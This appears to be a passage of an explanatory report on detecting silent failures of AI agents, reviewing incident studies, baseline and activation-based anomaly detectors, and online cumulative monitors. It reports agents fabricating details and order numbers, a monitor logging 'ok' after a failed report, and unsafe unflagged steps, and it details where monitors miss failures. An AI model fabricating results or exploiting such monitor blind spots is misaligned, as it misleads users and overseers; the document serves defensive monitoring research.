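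A person reading the assistant's output as a user found about 70% of the silent failures. Typical clues were a digest that seemed shallow or an analysis that never arrived. Wu then set aside 30 minutes a week for this kind of reading and kept finding more this way than through the automated checks.

Wu also assessed whether the 827 checks, as they stood beforehand, could have caught the first 15 incidents. They could have fully caught none and given partial warning of two. For 13 of the 15 (87%), Wu rated the checks added afterwards as at least half effective at blocking the same kind of failure.

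Wu included only failures that had already passed the checks, so the zero leaves out whatever the checks prevented and is less damning than it sounds. In 12 of the 15 incidents, the failure got through because no existing check covered that kind of problem, so running the same checks more often or more strictly would not have helped. The 87% also has a weakness, because it is mostly a judgement by the people who wrote the new checks about what those checks would block.

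The study covers one system with one owner, who may read its output more attentively than most users would. Wu classified the incidents with Claude, which had also helped build the system and write the paper, and no outsider repeated the classification. Its 22 incidents don't include failures that nobody had noticed by June. Most of them were faults in the software around the models rather than bad choices by an agent, so the study is better evidence for a general point about rules than for any estimate of how often agents choose wrongly.

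A similar failure occurred in Claude Code, a much larger product. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change on March 26, 2026 that was meant to clear old reasoning once from coding sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn, so Claude kept working while losing track of why it had made earlier choices. The change had passed human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. User complaints led to the fix on April 10, but relying on complaints is slow. Anthropic had trouble at first distinguishing complaints about this and two other changes from ordinary feedback.

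### Turning the reader into rules

Wu later tried to automate part of the human reader's work with five fixed rules drawn from past incidents, such as flagging error codes inside a digest (*Mechanizing the User's Eye*, 2026). If a rule fires, a language model reads the text and must quote evidence from it. In an offline test without the language model, the rules caught all six known bad outputs and flagged none of four good ones, but missed all four examples of new kinds of fabrication.

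Both results follow largely from how Wu built the test. The rules came from the known incidents, and Wu chose the new examples because no rule covered them. One of the new examples was a made-up conference acceptance. Its wording doesn't distinguish it from a real one, so a rule that looks for suspicious phrases can't catch it.

The monitor raised no alerts during twelve days of live use with alerts switched on, so Wu did not report its precision, the share of flagged outputs that are real errors. The lack of alerts could mean that nothing went wrong or that the rules missed it. Of the 24 incidents recorded by then, 16 had left no trace in any text the user would read, so checking the digests, however carefully, would not have caught them.

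The new monitor had ten silent failures of its own. In one, it read only the first 2,000 characters of a complete document and reported that the document was cut off. In another, it would have recorded "ok" on a day when it had failed to write its report.

### Looking first for what is different

In The Next Web, Hommes calls writing a rule after each failure "whack-a-mole", because the next failure will be one that nobody has described yet. He proposes looking first for unusual behaviour of any kind, then asking whether it is wrong. In an example from Entrepreneur, an agent searches for a person's profile, the tool correctly replies that the profile is unavailable, and the agent invents the missing details. A monitor could flag this run without anyone having foreseen the failure, provided the run differs enough from the agent's other searches.

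The argument depends on a premise that Hommes states: "Most of what the system does is good." If so, bad runs should be more common among unusual runs than among typical ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs are bad and people have time to read 200. A random 200 would contain about two bad runs. If bad runs are 15 times as common among the 200 most unusual runs as they are overall, reading those 200 would find 30. The other 70 look too ordinary to be selected, so they are missed. The size of the advantage, and whether it exists at all for a given agent, has to be measured. The coffee agent would still go undetected if it were compared only with its own past runs.

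Checking which unusual runs are real failures matters as much as finding them. Hommes told Entrepreneur that, while working in cybersecurity, he saw models produce large numbers of unusual signals that people had to separate from real incidents. Moyai's *Monitor AI agent logs for anomalies* describes a model that compares outliers with representative runs before anyone gets an alert. Hommes sells this service, and the two articles presenting his case include no test of it.

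Google's engineers write that, with a narrow exception for security audits, a system should never alert someone just because "something seems a bit weird". They also avoid systems that try to learn their own alert thresholds. They had seen the harm of too many alerts when the team running Bigtable, one of Google's databases, received so many that engineers often missed the few problems that affected users.

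The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Google's advice concerns alerts that interrupt an engineer, while an unusual run can wait in a queue for a model or a person to review. But the queue only helps if that review can reliably separate wrong runs from merely odd ones. Otherwise, people still get the false alarms a few hours later.

### Where rules still work

Rules remain the best tool for a failure that someone already understands. In Wu's first study, a mistake that an engineer fixed in one place reappeared in eight others two days later. After turning a lesson into an automatic scan of the whole codebase, Wu recorded no recurrence of that mistake by the end of the study. Such a rule takes little compute and produces the same result every time.

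But somebody also has to test the rules. Sixty-seven of Wu's checks had been running empty code for months and reporting success. Wu discovered this by deliberately breaking something a new check should have caught and seeing the check still pass.

Rules can also limit the damage from failures that nobody has foreseen. If the 500 kg threshold blocks orders instead of sending an alert, it stops the ninth order whether the cause is a wrong stock category, a stolen password or something nobody has thought of. Wu's system now intercepts any attempt by the model to write to a reserved file like HEARTBEAT.md, whatever the reason. Hommes also values spending controls and human approval for important actions. Such limits work best where a company can say in advance what an agent must never do. The coffee company can cap the quantity an agent buys, but it can't ban natural beans if it sometimes wants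 them.

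## Comparing a run with a baseline of normal runs

To find unusual runs, a monitor needs a description of the usual ones. Most methods build and use this baseline in five steps:

1. Choose *trusted runs*, which somebody has reason to believe went well.
2. Turn each run into *features*, meaning numbers such as how many tools the agent called.
3. Fit a description of the trusted runs, which can be as simple as an average and a typical spread for each feature.
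4. Score a new run by its distance from that description.
5. Flag the run if its score is above a threshold that only a chosen share of good runs should exceed.

Researchers call this *one-class* learning because the monitor learns from good runs alone. It suits companies that have thousands of ordinary runs but few labelled failures.

Suppose the coffee company trusts 200 past runs of its purchasing agent. They average three tool calls, with a standard deviation (typical spread) of one, so a run with eight calls scores 5. If the company accepts false alarms on 5% of good runs, it sets the threshold just below the ten highest scores among the 200. At 1%, only the top two runs would determine the threshold, so a low false-alarm rate requires many trusted runs. The company can't infer from this rate how many bad runs the monitor will catch, because that depends on whether the features change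 when a run goes wrong.

### An idea from intrusion detection

*A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) used an early version of this procedure to detect computer break-ins. Programs request services from the operating system through *system calls*, such as "open" and "read" for files. A complex program can produce a huge number of different call sequences, but the order of calls over short stretches turned out to be very regular. The researchers recorded which calls followed which within a small window during normal operation. They then scored a new run by the share of its pairs of calls that were missing from the record.

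Their worked example changes one call in a normal run of eight:

```
normal   open  read  mmap  mmap  open  getrlimit  mmap  close
new      open  read  mmap  open  open  getrlimit  mmap  close
```

Looking up to three calls ahead gives 18 pairs. The change creates four pairs that never occur in the normal run, such as "open" directly followed by "open", so the new run scores 4 out of 18, or 22%. Real programs were regular enough for this to work. For the mail program sendmail, 112 test messages produced over 1.5 million calls but only about 1,500 distinct pairs.

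Forrest and colleagues ignored the arguments of each call to keep the method simple. Applied to the coffee agent, the method would record that a stock check comes before an order, but not which beans were ordered. An order for natural beans would therefore match the record just as well as an order for washed beans.

In *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji (2008) explained that they monitored programs instead of people because server programs repeat a limited set of tasks, whereas earlier attempts to model users' habits drew criticism for raising too many false alarms. An agent is probably less predictable than a server program but more predictable than a person, since its tools are fixed but people can ask it for almost anything.

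Even simple programs behaved differently from site to site. Only 29% of the distinct call sequences that a printing program produced at MIT also appeared in the University of New Mexico's record, so a baseline from one site would have flagged a lot of normal activity at the other. Many of the anomalies the method found were failed print jobs or badly configured systems, not attacks. Finding these problems is useful, but someone first has to investigate each anomaly to identify it.

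### What to measure in a run

The choice of features determines which failures can affect the score. Four kinds of features are common for agents, and a single order for the wrong beans would barely change most of them.

| Features | What the baseline describes | Effect of one order for natural beans instead of washed |
|---|---|---|
| Counts and times | Usual numbers of steps, tools and tokens, and usual duration | Probably none |
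| Text embeddings | Usual content of the messages or tool calls | Small: one product code differs |
| Graphs | Which agents and tools usually follow one another | None |
| Internal activations | The model's usual internal state before it acts | Unknown |

Counts and times are the easiest to collect, because standard traces already contain most of them. A *text embedding* takes more work. It is a list of numbers that a small language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

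In *Trajectory Guard* (2026), Advani first averaged the embeddings of all the steps in a run and applied standard one-class detectors. Their F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, stayed below 0.70 because averaging diluted the bad steps. A single wrong step in a run of 20 contributes only a twentieth of the average. Advani then trained the embedding model to place each task close to runs that suit it, so that a run could stand out if it was wrong for its task but normal for another. F1 rose to about 0.82, but the method was brittle when the format of the runs changed.

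Graphs keep the order of events, which an average discards. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns from normal logs which tools come before which others and which can swap places. The monitor flags a run that breaks this order. If the order is familiar, a further check compares the content of the calls. In one example, an agent at a clinic sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department. The sequence of tools is normal for other patients, so only the content check can catch the mistake.

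Liu and colleagues tested this monitor in two settings, healthcare and corporate purchasing, each with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal behaviours. The F1 scores were 0.93 and 0.96. But every abnormal case broke either the order of the calls or the consistency of their content, the two things the monitor checks, so the scores are a poor guide to how well it detects other kinds of failure.

A graph can also come from predictions instead of past runs. In He, Wu and colleagues' *SentinelAgent* (2025), agents and tools are points in a graph, and messages and calls are arrows between them. A language model predicts normal and suspicious behaviour from the system's configuration, and security experts correct its predictions. This avoids the need for trusted runs, but it depends on people foreseeing what the system might do. *SentinelAgent* rejects treating every path outside the predicted normal ones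 as a possible attack, because that would cause too many false alarms.

In one of the two case studies, on an email assistant, the attacks followed the same path through the graph as legitimate replies, so the monitor had to examine the messages and arguments to tell them apart. It detected the staged attacks, but two case studies are too few to show how often it would miss an attack or flag a good run.

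### A 98% accuracy and what it measures

Counts and path lengths produced some of the highest published scores. In November 2025, Pathak and colleagues reported results for two multi-agent systems. One used 3 agents and 9 tools to answer questions about the stock market, and the other used 9 agents and 6 tools to research and write texts. The researchers varied the users' questions, the standing instructions and the underlying models, then computed 16 features for each run, covering tokens, timing, the path through agents and tools, the prompts, and the model.

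| Method | What it learned from | Accuracy, stock market | Accuracy, research and writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Runs labelled normal or anomalous | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| SVDD | Normal runs only | 96.5% | 89.6% |
| K-means | Runs without labels | 85.3% | 83.0% |

XGBoost combines many small decision trees, SVDD draws a tight boundary around the normal runs, and K-means sorts runs into groups and treats small or sparse groups as anomalous. Since most of the runs were anomalous, a monitor that flagged everything would have scored about 62% and 64%. SVDD's result looks especially attractive because it scored nearly as well as XGBoost without learning from any labelled failures.

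The labels make these results much less impressive. A run counted as anomalous if it left the path an expert had set for that question ("drift"), called any agent or tool more than once (a "cycle"), or recorded an error. By this standard, an assistant that looked up two share prices with the same tool would be in a cycle. The recorded errors weren't silent, and a simple rule could have found them. Pathak and colleagues list answers with missing details among the silent failures, but no label depended on whether the answer was complete or correct.

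These labels also overlap with the features. The most influential features included the number of tools called, the total number of steps and the number of distinct steps. When an agent repeats a tool, the total number of steps rises but the number of distinct steps doesn't, so comparing the two nearly reveals whether the run contains a cycle. XGBoost and SVDD may have done little more than relearn a rule from the researchers' labelling script.

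The missed anomalies support this reading. Of 438 anomalous stock-market runs in the test, XGBoost missed 13, and SVDD missed the same 13 and three more. Pathak and colleagues report that the hard cases included short runs that drifted from the expected path without repeating a step or raising an error. These are the anomalies in the study most like the coffee order.

The paper lists 4,275 runs in the stock-market collection, but the 1,804 normal and 2,921 anomalous runs add up to 4,725. The reported accuracies fit the larger number, so the smaller one is probably a typo with two digits swapped, which doesn't affect the results.

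### Distance inside the model

Naagarajan and Streif avoided the overlap by taking their labels from the final state of a database, which isn't among the detector's features. Their agent, built on Llama-3.1-8B, served simulated customers of an airline and a shop. Just before each step, they recorded the 4,096 activations in the model's last layer. The trusted runs supplied an average and a standard deviation for each of these numbers. The score of a step is its root-mean-square distance from the averages, measured in standard deviations:

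```
z_t = ‖ (h_t − μ) / σ ‖ / √d

h_t    activations before step t
μ, σ   average and standard deviation of each activation in trusted runs
d      number of activations (here 4,096)

score of the run = the largest z_t
```

If a step had only two activations, one 3 standard deviations from its average and the other 1, it would score √((9 + 1) / 2), or about 2.2. A run's score is that of its most unusual step, so a long stretch of normal steps can't offset a strange one the way it did in Advani's averages. The agent already computes the activations, and scoring a run takes about a millisecond or less. The method requires access to the model's internals, which most customers of hosted models don't have.

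In the main test of 660 runs, the researchers used the 64 successes as the trusted runs and left each one out of the baseline when scoring it. The table compares the detector with simpler signals and with the researchers' own versions of two earlier kinds of anomaly detector.

| Signal | AUROC, all runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
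| Repeated calls and repeated text | 0.670 | – | – |
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Tool order not seen in trusted runs | 0.619 | – | – |
| Text embedding | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |

The activations did best, and their lead over transcript length and text is too large to be due to chance. Repetition and unfamiliar tool order were weak signals because most of these failures were omissions, and an agent that stops early need not repeat anything. Only 27% of the failed runs contained a repeated tool call or transition, compared with 14% of the successful ones.

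The activations' advantage over step counts is less certain. On the airline tasks, the two scored almost the same, 0.783 and 0.769. The activations scored higher on the retail tasks, where only 18 of 460 runs succeeded. Run length also affects the detector's score, because a longer run has more chances to contain one very unusual step. After Naagarajan and Streif statistically removed the effect of transcript length, AUROC for the activations fell from 0.787 to 0.679.

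Only 10% of runs succeeded, so the trusted runs were exceptions rather than typical runs, as they would be in a working business. They probably came mostly from the easier tasks. The agent attempted each task several times, so leaving out one successful run can still leave other successes on the same task in the baseline. The detector might therefore be partly recognizing easy tasks rather than success. Comparing good and bad runs of the same task would separate the two.

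Many of the failed runs also contained a tool error that an ordinary monitor could have noticed, so Naagarajan and Streif ran a separate test on 73 failures and 62 successes without any tool error. The activations had an AUROC of 0.624 (95% confidence interval 0.523 to 0.720), meaning a random failure scores higher than a random success about 62% of the time. The text embedding's AUROC was 0.582, which could have been chance. Naagarajan and Streif consider 0.624 the fair figure to report for failures with no surface sign.

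The results were mixed on other tasks. In seven tests on school mathematics and financial questions, where a silent failure was a confident wrong answer, AUROC for the activations ranged from 0.63 to 0.81. The activations beat the text embedding in six tests, but transcript length alone did better than the activations in two of the seven and equally well in a third. Naagarajan and Streif suggest that a wrong answer disturbs the model's internal state less than giving up does.

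Detectors based on text embeddings and on activations sometimes catch different failures. In an earlier collection of 165 runs, with thresholds that allowed false alarms on 10% of good runs, both detectors flagged 62 of 144 failures and both missed 36. The activation detector alone caught 18, including runs in which the agent tried to change an order using a made-up order number. The agent's internal state was abnormal before such a call, even though the call itself was worded normally. The text detector alone caught 28, including very short runs in which the agent immediately handed the customer to a human.

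Together with a check for tool errors, these two signals caught 63% of failures at the same 10% false-alarm rate. If 100 of 10,000 runs were bad, the monitor would flag 63 of them along with 990 good runs, so about 6% of the flagged runs would be bad. That is about six times the rate from picking runs at random. A stricter threshold raises the advantage to about ten times while catching 58% of failures. These estimates are rough because the collection had only 21 successes, so a 10% false-alarm rate means about two runs.

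All of these scores compare each step with the same average, wherever the step comes in the run. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead models how a run's activations normally develop from the user's request to the end. Its method learns from 100 successful runs to reconstruct the activations at each step. A step that it reconstructs badly gets a high anomaly score, and the threshold comes from held-out successful runs. The method identified faulty steps better than the prompted language models in the paper's comparison, and at least 200 times faster. But it was tested only on runs already known to have failed, so the results don't establish whether it can distinguish a failed run from a successful one.

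### A different customer can break the baseline

The text embedding's score of 0.551 depends on which model plays the customer. In the collection of 165 runs, GPT-4o played the customer and the text detector reached an AUROC of 0.805, slightly above the activations at 0.781. Naagarajan and Streif then generated runs with an open model, Qwen2.5-32B, as the customer and kept the agent's way of choosing words the same. The text detector's AUROC fell to 0.547, while that of the activations rose to 0.810.

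The text detector reads only the agent's messages, so the customer must have affected it indirectly. A different customer asks and answers differently, which changes the agent's replies in both good and bad runs. The difference in wording that separated good runs from bad ones with GPT-4o seems to have largely disappeared with Qwen. The two collections contained only 21 and 13 successes, but the larger collection of 660 runs, also with Qwen, gave nearly the same low score.

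Mixing different kinds of task may have lowered the text detector's score. In the larger collection, it did better on the airline runs alone (0.694) and the retail runs alone (0.612) than on both together. Mixing also made transcript length a less useful signal, because failed runs were longer than successful ones in the airline tasks but slightly shorter in the retail tasks. A company whose agent does several jobs should probably build a separate baseline for each.

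Real customers vary much more than two language models do, so a text baseline that works well against a simulated customer could fail when people start using the agent. The company would need new labelled failures to find out.

### When the usual run is the wrong one

The method works only if common runs are good, and the coffee agent in The Next Web makes the same mistake every time. Better features wouldn't help, because even a detector that read every argument perfectly would learn that the wrong product code is normal.

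*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) measured how often agents are wrong in a consistent way. Four models each attempted 200 questions ten times, and each question required combining facts from several articles. When a model used at most two different sequences of actions across its attempts at a question, it was right 82–87% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 41–65% when it used four or more.

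Disagreement between runs is therefore a useful warning. For each model, the best measure of disagreement predicted wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.78. But on 5.5–10% of the questions, a model followed the same one or two paths across its runs and its most common answer was wrong. These consistent mistakes made up 61% of the errors by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most consistent of the four models, and 25% of those by Llama 3.1 70B, the least consistent. Disagreement also predicted wrong answers least well for Claude. If newer agents are more consistent, a growing share of their errors may look normal.

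The true rate of consistent error is somewhat lower than these figures, because about 30% of the apparent cases on the hardest questions were correct answers that the automatic scoring had rejected, such as "Kelly Osbourne" for "Kelly Lee Osbourne". The agent also had only three tools, and its actions had no lasting effects. A purchasing agent can't place the same order ten times to see whether the orders agree, although a company could run it against a simulated supplier.

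A baseline can expose a consistent mistake only if it contains runs that don't share the mistake. The coffee company could compare the agent's orders with its human buyers' past orders, or with orders by another agent that received the same instructions. Either comparison would make the wrong product code stand out. Past orders would be less helpful for a product that nobody had bought before.

A monitor can just as easily flag a run that is correct but unusual. A first order for decaffeinated beans, a new supplier or an unusually difficult request may produce a high score even when the agent has done everything right. Building the baseline only from successful runs makes this worse, because difficult tasks succeed less often, so the baseline contains few examples of them. The monitor may then flag good work on difficult tasks, where real failures are also most likely.

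### Who certifies the trusted runs

These methods are called "label-free" because they need no labelled failures, but somebody still has to decide which runs succeeded. Naagarajan and Streif define trusted runs as successes that a company can recognize from what happens afterwards. On a benchmark, the final database shows immediately whether a run succeeded. The coffee company might have to wait until somebody opens the sacks, and a lack of complaints before then would be little evidence of success.

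A correct outcome doesn't prove that a run was normal. *OpenClawBench* (2026) examined 31,135 runs that had passed an outcome check and labelled 2,904 of them (9.3%) as anomalous because of the steps the agent took. The problems included ignored errors and unsafe changes to outside systems. If a company included every run with the right outcome in its baseline, its monitor would treat such steps as normal and be less likely to flag later successful runs with similar problems.

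In 1996, Forrest and colleagues faced a similar choice between recording real mail and writing messages that exercised as many normal uses of sendmail as they could think of. They wrote the messages. For an agent, the equivalent is a set of test tasks whose results people have checked. Runs on these tasks are cleaner than records of daily use, but they cover only the requests that somebody imagined, so other legitimate requests will look strange.

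The harm from a few bad runs in the trusted set depends on how the monitor uses them. Naagarajan and Streif added failed runs to their 21 trusted ones. When failures made up 30% of the set, AUROC for the activation baseline was 0.849, compared with 0.842 for the clean set, while AUROC for the text baseline fell from 0.857 to 0.753. They attribute the difference to what each method averages. The activation baseline averages over steps, and most steps in a run that fails by omission are normal until the agent gives up. The text baseline uses one embedding for each run, so the distinctive wording of a failed run goes directly into the average.

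This tolerance applies to a random mixture of failures, most of them omissions. It wouldn't protect against 30 runs that all contain the same wrong product code. Methods that record which sequences have occurred are also more easily corrupted than averages, because one bad run can make its sequence permanently acceptable. In Liu and colleagues' method, for example, new runs can add relationships between tools but cannot remove old ones. A company using such a method needs a way to delete a bad run and rebuild the baseline.

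### When to refit

Even a clean baseline goes out of date as users, tools and models change, and one that is never updated will eventually flag every day as anomalous. *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, from Amazon Web Services, recommends collecting two to four weeks of measurements before relying on a baseline. It then recommends updating the baseline over a moving window, weekly for an agent that is still changing and monthly or less often for a stable one.

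When a baseline updates automatically, failures can become part of it. Suppose a change in the catalogue makes the coffee agent start ordering natural beans, and the company's baseline is a moving window of the last four weeks. On the first day the orders look unusual. If nobody investigates, after four weeks the window contains only wrong orders, and the alerts stop. A slow decline can also go unnoticed, because each week looks much like the one before. The company could keep an older, checked baseline alongside the moving one, so that new orders are still compared with correct ones.

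The two baselines would also help distinguish sudden from gradual change. If a run is unusual by both, something has probably just changed. If thousands of runs are normal by the recent baseline but unusual by the old one, the agent's work has shifted over time, and a person should check whether the shift was intended before retiring the old baseline.

There is little evidence on how quickly agent baselines become outdated. Naagarajan and Streif simulated a mild change by making the agent's choice of words more random. With the old baseline, AUROC fell from 0.818 to 0.793, and a new baseline raised it to 0.814. But AUROC measures only how runs rank. If a change raised the scores of good and bad runs equally, AUROC would stay the same while far more good runs crossed the old threshold. A company should also watch the flag rate after any change.

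Replacing the model is a much larger change than adjusting its randomness. Naagarajan and Streif state that their baseline doesn't carry over to a different agent. A new model's activations have different meanings, and their number may differ too. Counts and text keep the same form, but they will also change if the new model plans more carefully or writes shorter messages. AWS recommends linking anomalies to updates of the model and its configuration, so that staff can see when a wave of alerts began.

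Even when the company knows that an update caused the alerts, it still has to check whether the new behaviour is good and certify a new set of trusted runs. Until it has enough, the monitor is at its weakest, just when the agent's behaviour is least familiar. Running the new model on already checked tasks before release would shorten this period. In tests by Naagarajan and Streif, a baseline of five successful runs ranked runs almost as well as a baseline of 21, but setting a strict false-alarm rate would still take hundreds.

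## Detecting a deviation while the run is under way

A monitor that scores finished runs can keep the coffee company from repeating a bad order, but it can't stop the first one. An online monitor scores a run after every step, using only the *prefix*, the part of the trajectory that exists so far. *Dream2Discern* (2026) defines one version of the task as predicting from the prefix whether the run will end in failure. The monitor has no access to later steps, the final result or the number of steps remaining.

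The operator can then let the agent continue, stop it, or have it ask a person. The choice is hard because a later step may repair an earlier one. For example, if the purchasing agent orders natural beans by mistake, it may notice the error when it reads the confirmation, and cancel. Stopping it right after the order would prevent the cancellation and leave the company with 60 kg of the wrong coffee.

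*AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2026) reports a false alarm of this kind. Two agents were working on an algebra problem, and a checking tool returned a message that the answer was wrong because 13 is not 11. The monitor raised an alarm before the checking agent reworked the problem, one turn later, and correctly confirmed 11.

### Early warnings and false alarms

A monitor that waits longer has more evidence but leaves less time to act. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured how late the evidence tends to arrive. They gave three language models failed conversations and agent runs from five collections, along with how each had ended, and had the models rate every turn from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the failure. Only 5–11% of turns averaged 4 or more. The first such turn came, on average, 59–84% of the way through, depending on the collection. People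 who rated 50 of the runs found a similar pattern.

These ratings were made in hindsight, so they don't show how early a monitor could have predicted failure. A request may be recognizably difficult from the first message, before anything has gone wrong.

When the only labels are final outcomes, the simplest way to train an online monitor is to label every prefix of a failed run a failure, even a prefix that contains only a greeting. Baidya and colleagues found that a predictor trained this way raised alarms early but was less accurate. They added a component that learns which turns carry the evidence. The best accuracy rose from 69.5% to 81.3% on customer-support conversations, but only from 74.8% to 76.8% on AppWorld, the benchmark of email, payment and shopping tasks.

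The system also has a setting, α, that controls how much accuracy counts relative to speed, and an operator can change it without retraining. A company could set it low for an agent that moves money, accepting more false alarms, and high for one that drafts replies.

Checking after every step makes a false alarm more likely over the whole run, because each check could raise one. If a monitor wrongly fired on 1% of normal steps, and these errors were independent, it would interrupt 26% of good 30-step runs. Setting the threshold from the highest score in each good run is safer, because the allowed false-alarm rate then applies to whole runs.

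### Learning the usual sequence of steps

Unlike the averaged embeddings in the previous section, the final design in *Trajectory Guard* keeps the order of steps by using a *recurrent autoencoder*. A recurrent network processes one step at a time, updating a summary of 128 numbers, and a second network rebuilds the whole sequence from that summary. After training on good sequences, the two networks should rebuild normal sequences well and strange ones badly.

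Like Advani's earlier version, this design also learns to place each sequence close to its own task and away from other tasks. Training minimizes both errors together:

```
total error = task mismatch + 0.5 × reconstruction error
```

Advani trained it on 5,752 good sequences. Some were lists of plain-language commands for work in fields such as banking and telecom, and others were lists of tool calls. For testing, GPT-5 made bad sequences by inserting one to three invalid steps into good ones. In one example, it added "Search for new applications to download" and "Check for scheduled tower maintenance" to a customer's telecom requests.

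| Method | F1 on artificial errors | Time per sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Guard | 0.92 | 32 ms |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 as a judge | 0.95 | 603 ms |
| GPT-4o mini as a judge | 0.92 | 735 ms |
| DeepSeek v3.2 as a judge | 0.85 | 557 ms |
| Best standard detector on averaged embeddings | 0.69 | – |

Training with both the task comparison and the reconstruction gave an F1 of 0.92 on the validation set, compared with 0.82 for the task comparison alone and 0.75 for the reconstruction alone. F1 fell from 0.96 for sequences of two to five steps to 0.87 for those of eleven or more, probably because the longer sequences had to fit into the same 128 numbers.

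Advani also tested the monitor on failures from two outside collections, and it detected 86% and 92% of them. Neither collection contained normal runs, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The "real-time" in the paper's title refers to how quickly the monitor scores a sequence. The tests used complete sequences, so they don't establish how early in a run the monitor would detect a problem.

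### Making bad runs out of good ones

Inserting a strange step leaves the rest of the run unchanged, whereas a real mistake usually affects what the agent does next. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, therefore changed one step of a good run and had a language model write the remaining steps to follow from the change. They made three kinds of bad run:

- For a task failure, they replaced the agent's reasoning with a flawed version or gave it a wrong tool or argument.
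- For an inefficient run, they added a loop or a detour that didn't affect the result.
- For a run that should have stopped, they removed a necessary tool, or inserted a message that the task was complete, and had the agent carry on.

This method labels the faulty step automatically, because the researchers chose which step to make faulty. They started with 34,436 good runs in areas such as mathematics, coding and web browsing, and produced 31,742 bad ones. They paired each bad run with its original, which gave a collection of 63,484 runs. Human reviewers checked a sample of 500 and agreed with the labeled type of error in 96.2% of cases and with its labeled position in 94.5%.

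The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to classify a run as normal or anomalous and identify the first faulty step. On held-out runs it had an F1 of 81.8%, averaged over the two classes. The same model without this training scored 70.4%, and the larger Qwen3-8B scored 67.9%. The trained model also identified the faulty step and described the error acceptably in 53.8% of cases, while no untrained model exceeded 10%. All the untrained models were small, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a frontier model would do.

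Some of the skill carried over to new kinds of tasks. A version trained without any tasks in simulated physical environments scored 83.1% on those tasks, almost as high as a version trained on them. But it scored only 38.3% at locating the error, compared with 52.5% for the version trained on them.

Half the test runs were bad, a far higher share than in normal business use. The scores imply that TrajAD catches about 82% of bad runs and wrongly flags about 17% of good ones. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 runs were bad, it would flag about 82 of them and about 1,700 good runs. The proposed live version would check a run every few steps and send the agent back to the point before the error, but the reported experiments scored complete runs.

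Artificial errors also leave out the cases that make online monitoring hard, in which an agent notices a mistake and fixes it. Liu and colleagues instructed the model to continue consistently with the inserted error, so their bad runs contain few, if any, of these recoveries. A monitor trained on those runs therefore has few examples to learn from of when to let an agent continue after a mistake.

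The inserted errors may also be easier to recognize than an agent's own. An agent chooses a wrong product code because it looks right in context, while a model told to spoil a run may insert a more obvious error. A detector can learn patterns specific to the model that wrote the errors, a risk that *Trajectory Guard* acknowledges. Both systems need testing on mistakes that agents made without being told to.

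### Adding up small surprises

Some failures develop gradually, and no single step is strange enough to trigger an alarm. A *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until the total is large. E. S. Page published the method in 1954. For each step it takes a surprise score, x_t, and updates a running total, S_t:

```
S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)        S_0 = 0
alarm when S_t > h
```

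The allowance k is the surprise the operator considers normal for one step. Only surprise above k adds to the total, and a step with less than k reduces it. The threshold h is how much excess must build up before the alarm goes off.

Suppose k = 0.5 and h = 3, and a run produces these invented scores:

| Step | Surprise x_t | x_t − k | Total S_t | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 | No |
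| 2 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | No |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 | No |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.6 | No |
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 3.4 | Yes |

The highest single score is 1.6, and a good run might contain one such step, but four consecutive scores above 1 are less likely. The total passes 3 at the fifth step.

The total can't fall below zero, so low scores early in a run don't offset high scores later. If the total could go negative, five more opening steps with a score of 0.2 would have lowered it by another 1.5, and the same four surprising steps would have brought it only to 1.6. Accumulating scores delays detection, so a run that ends two steps after going wrong may never reach the threshold.

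### A cumulative alarm on running agents

In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) built a monitor on this formula and tested it on agents running on four models. The monitor reads three channels at each step: a numerical summary of the text, the model's uncertainty about the words it chose, and facts about the action, such as its type, its duration and whether it raised an error. A small recurrent network predicts the next values in each channel, and the prediction error becomes the surprise score.

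Each channel has its own cumulative sum, and the alarm is based on the largest, because averaging the channels would hide a change that affected only the four uncertainty numbers among dozens of others. All the fitting uses healthy runs. The threshold is set from the highest total in each run of a separate healthy set, with a 5% allowance for false alarms. Fitting the network takes 1.7 seconds, and collecting the data and scoring it take less than a millisecond in total per step.

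The full collection contains 2,823 runs. In one place the paper says that all of them used live agents with real tools, but elsewhere it says that 770 did. Dubey disrupted many runs on purpose, and the detection rate depended heavily on the kind of disruption.

| Disruption | Share detected, by collection |
|---|---|
| Agent repeats itself in a loop | 48–100% |
| Tool errors follow one another | 17–100% |
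| Agent switches to another goal | 66–86% in four of five collections |
| Tool returns garbled data | 5–50% |
| Search returns the wrong document | 0–20% |

The monitor was good at detecting changes in the agent's behaviour but often missed errors that affected only the content. Dubey then added nine measures of content, such as whether a search result resembled the query. Across ten collections, detection of corrupted content rose from 27% to 58%, and detection of disrupted behaviour rose from 74% to 79%. Dubey acknowledges that the monitor still cannot detect a wrong number in the right format. It would also miss a wrong but valid product code.

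Dubey compared the recurrent network with a detector that uses much less compute and has no memory of earlier steps. The network's advantage also depended on how long the run continued after the disruption. Its detection rate was 40 percentage points higher when at least nine steps followed, but only 9 points higher when three or fewer did.

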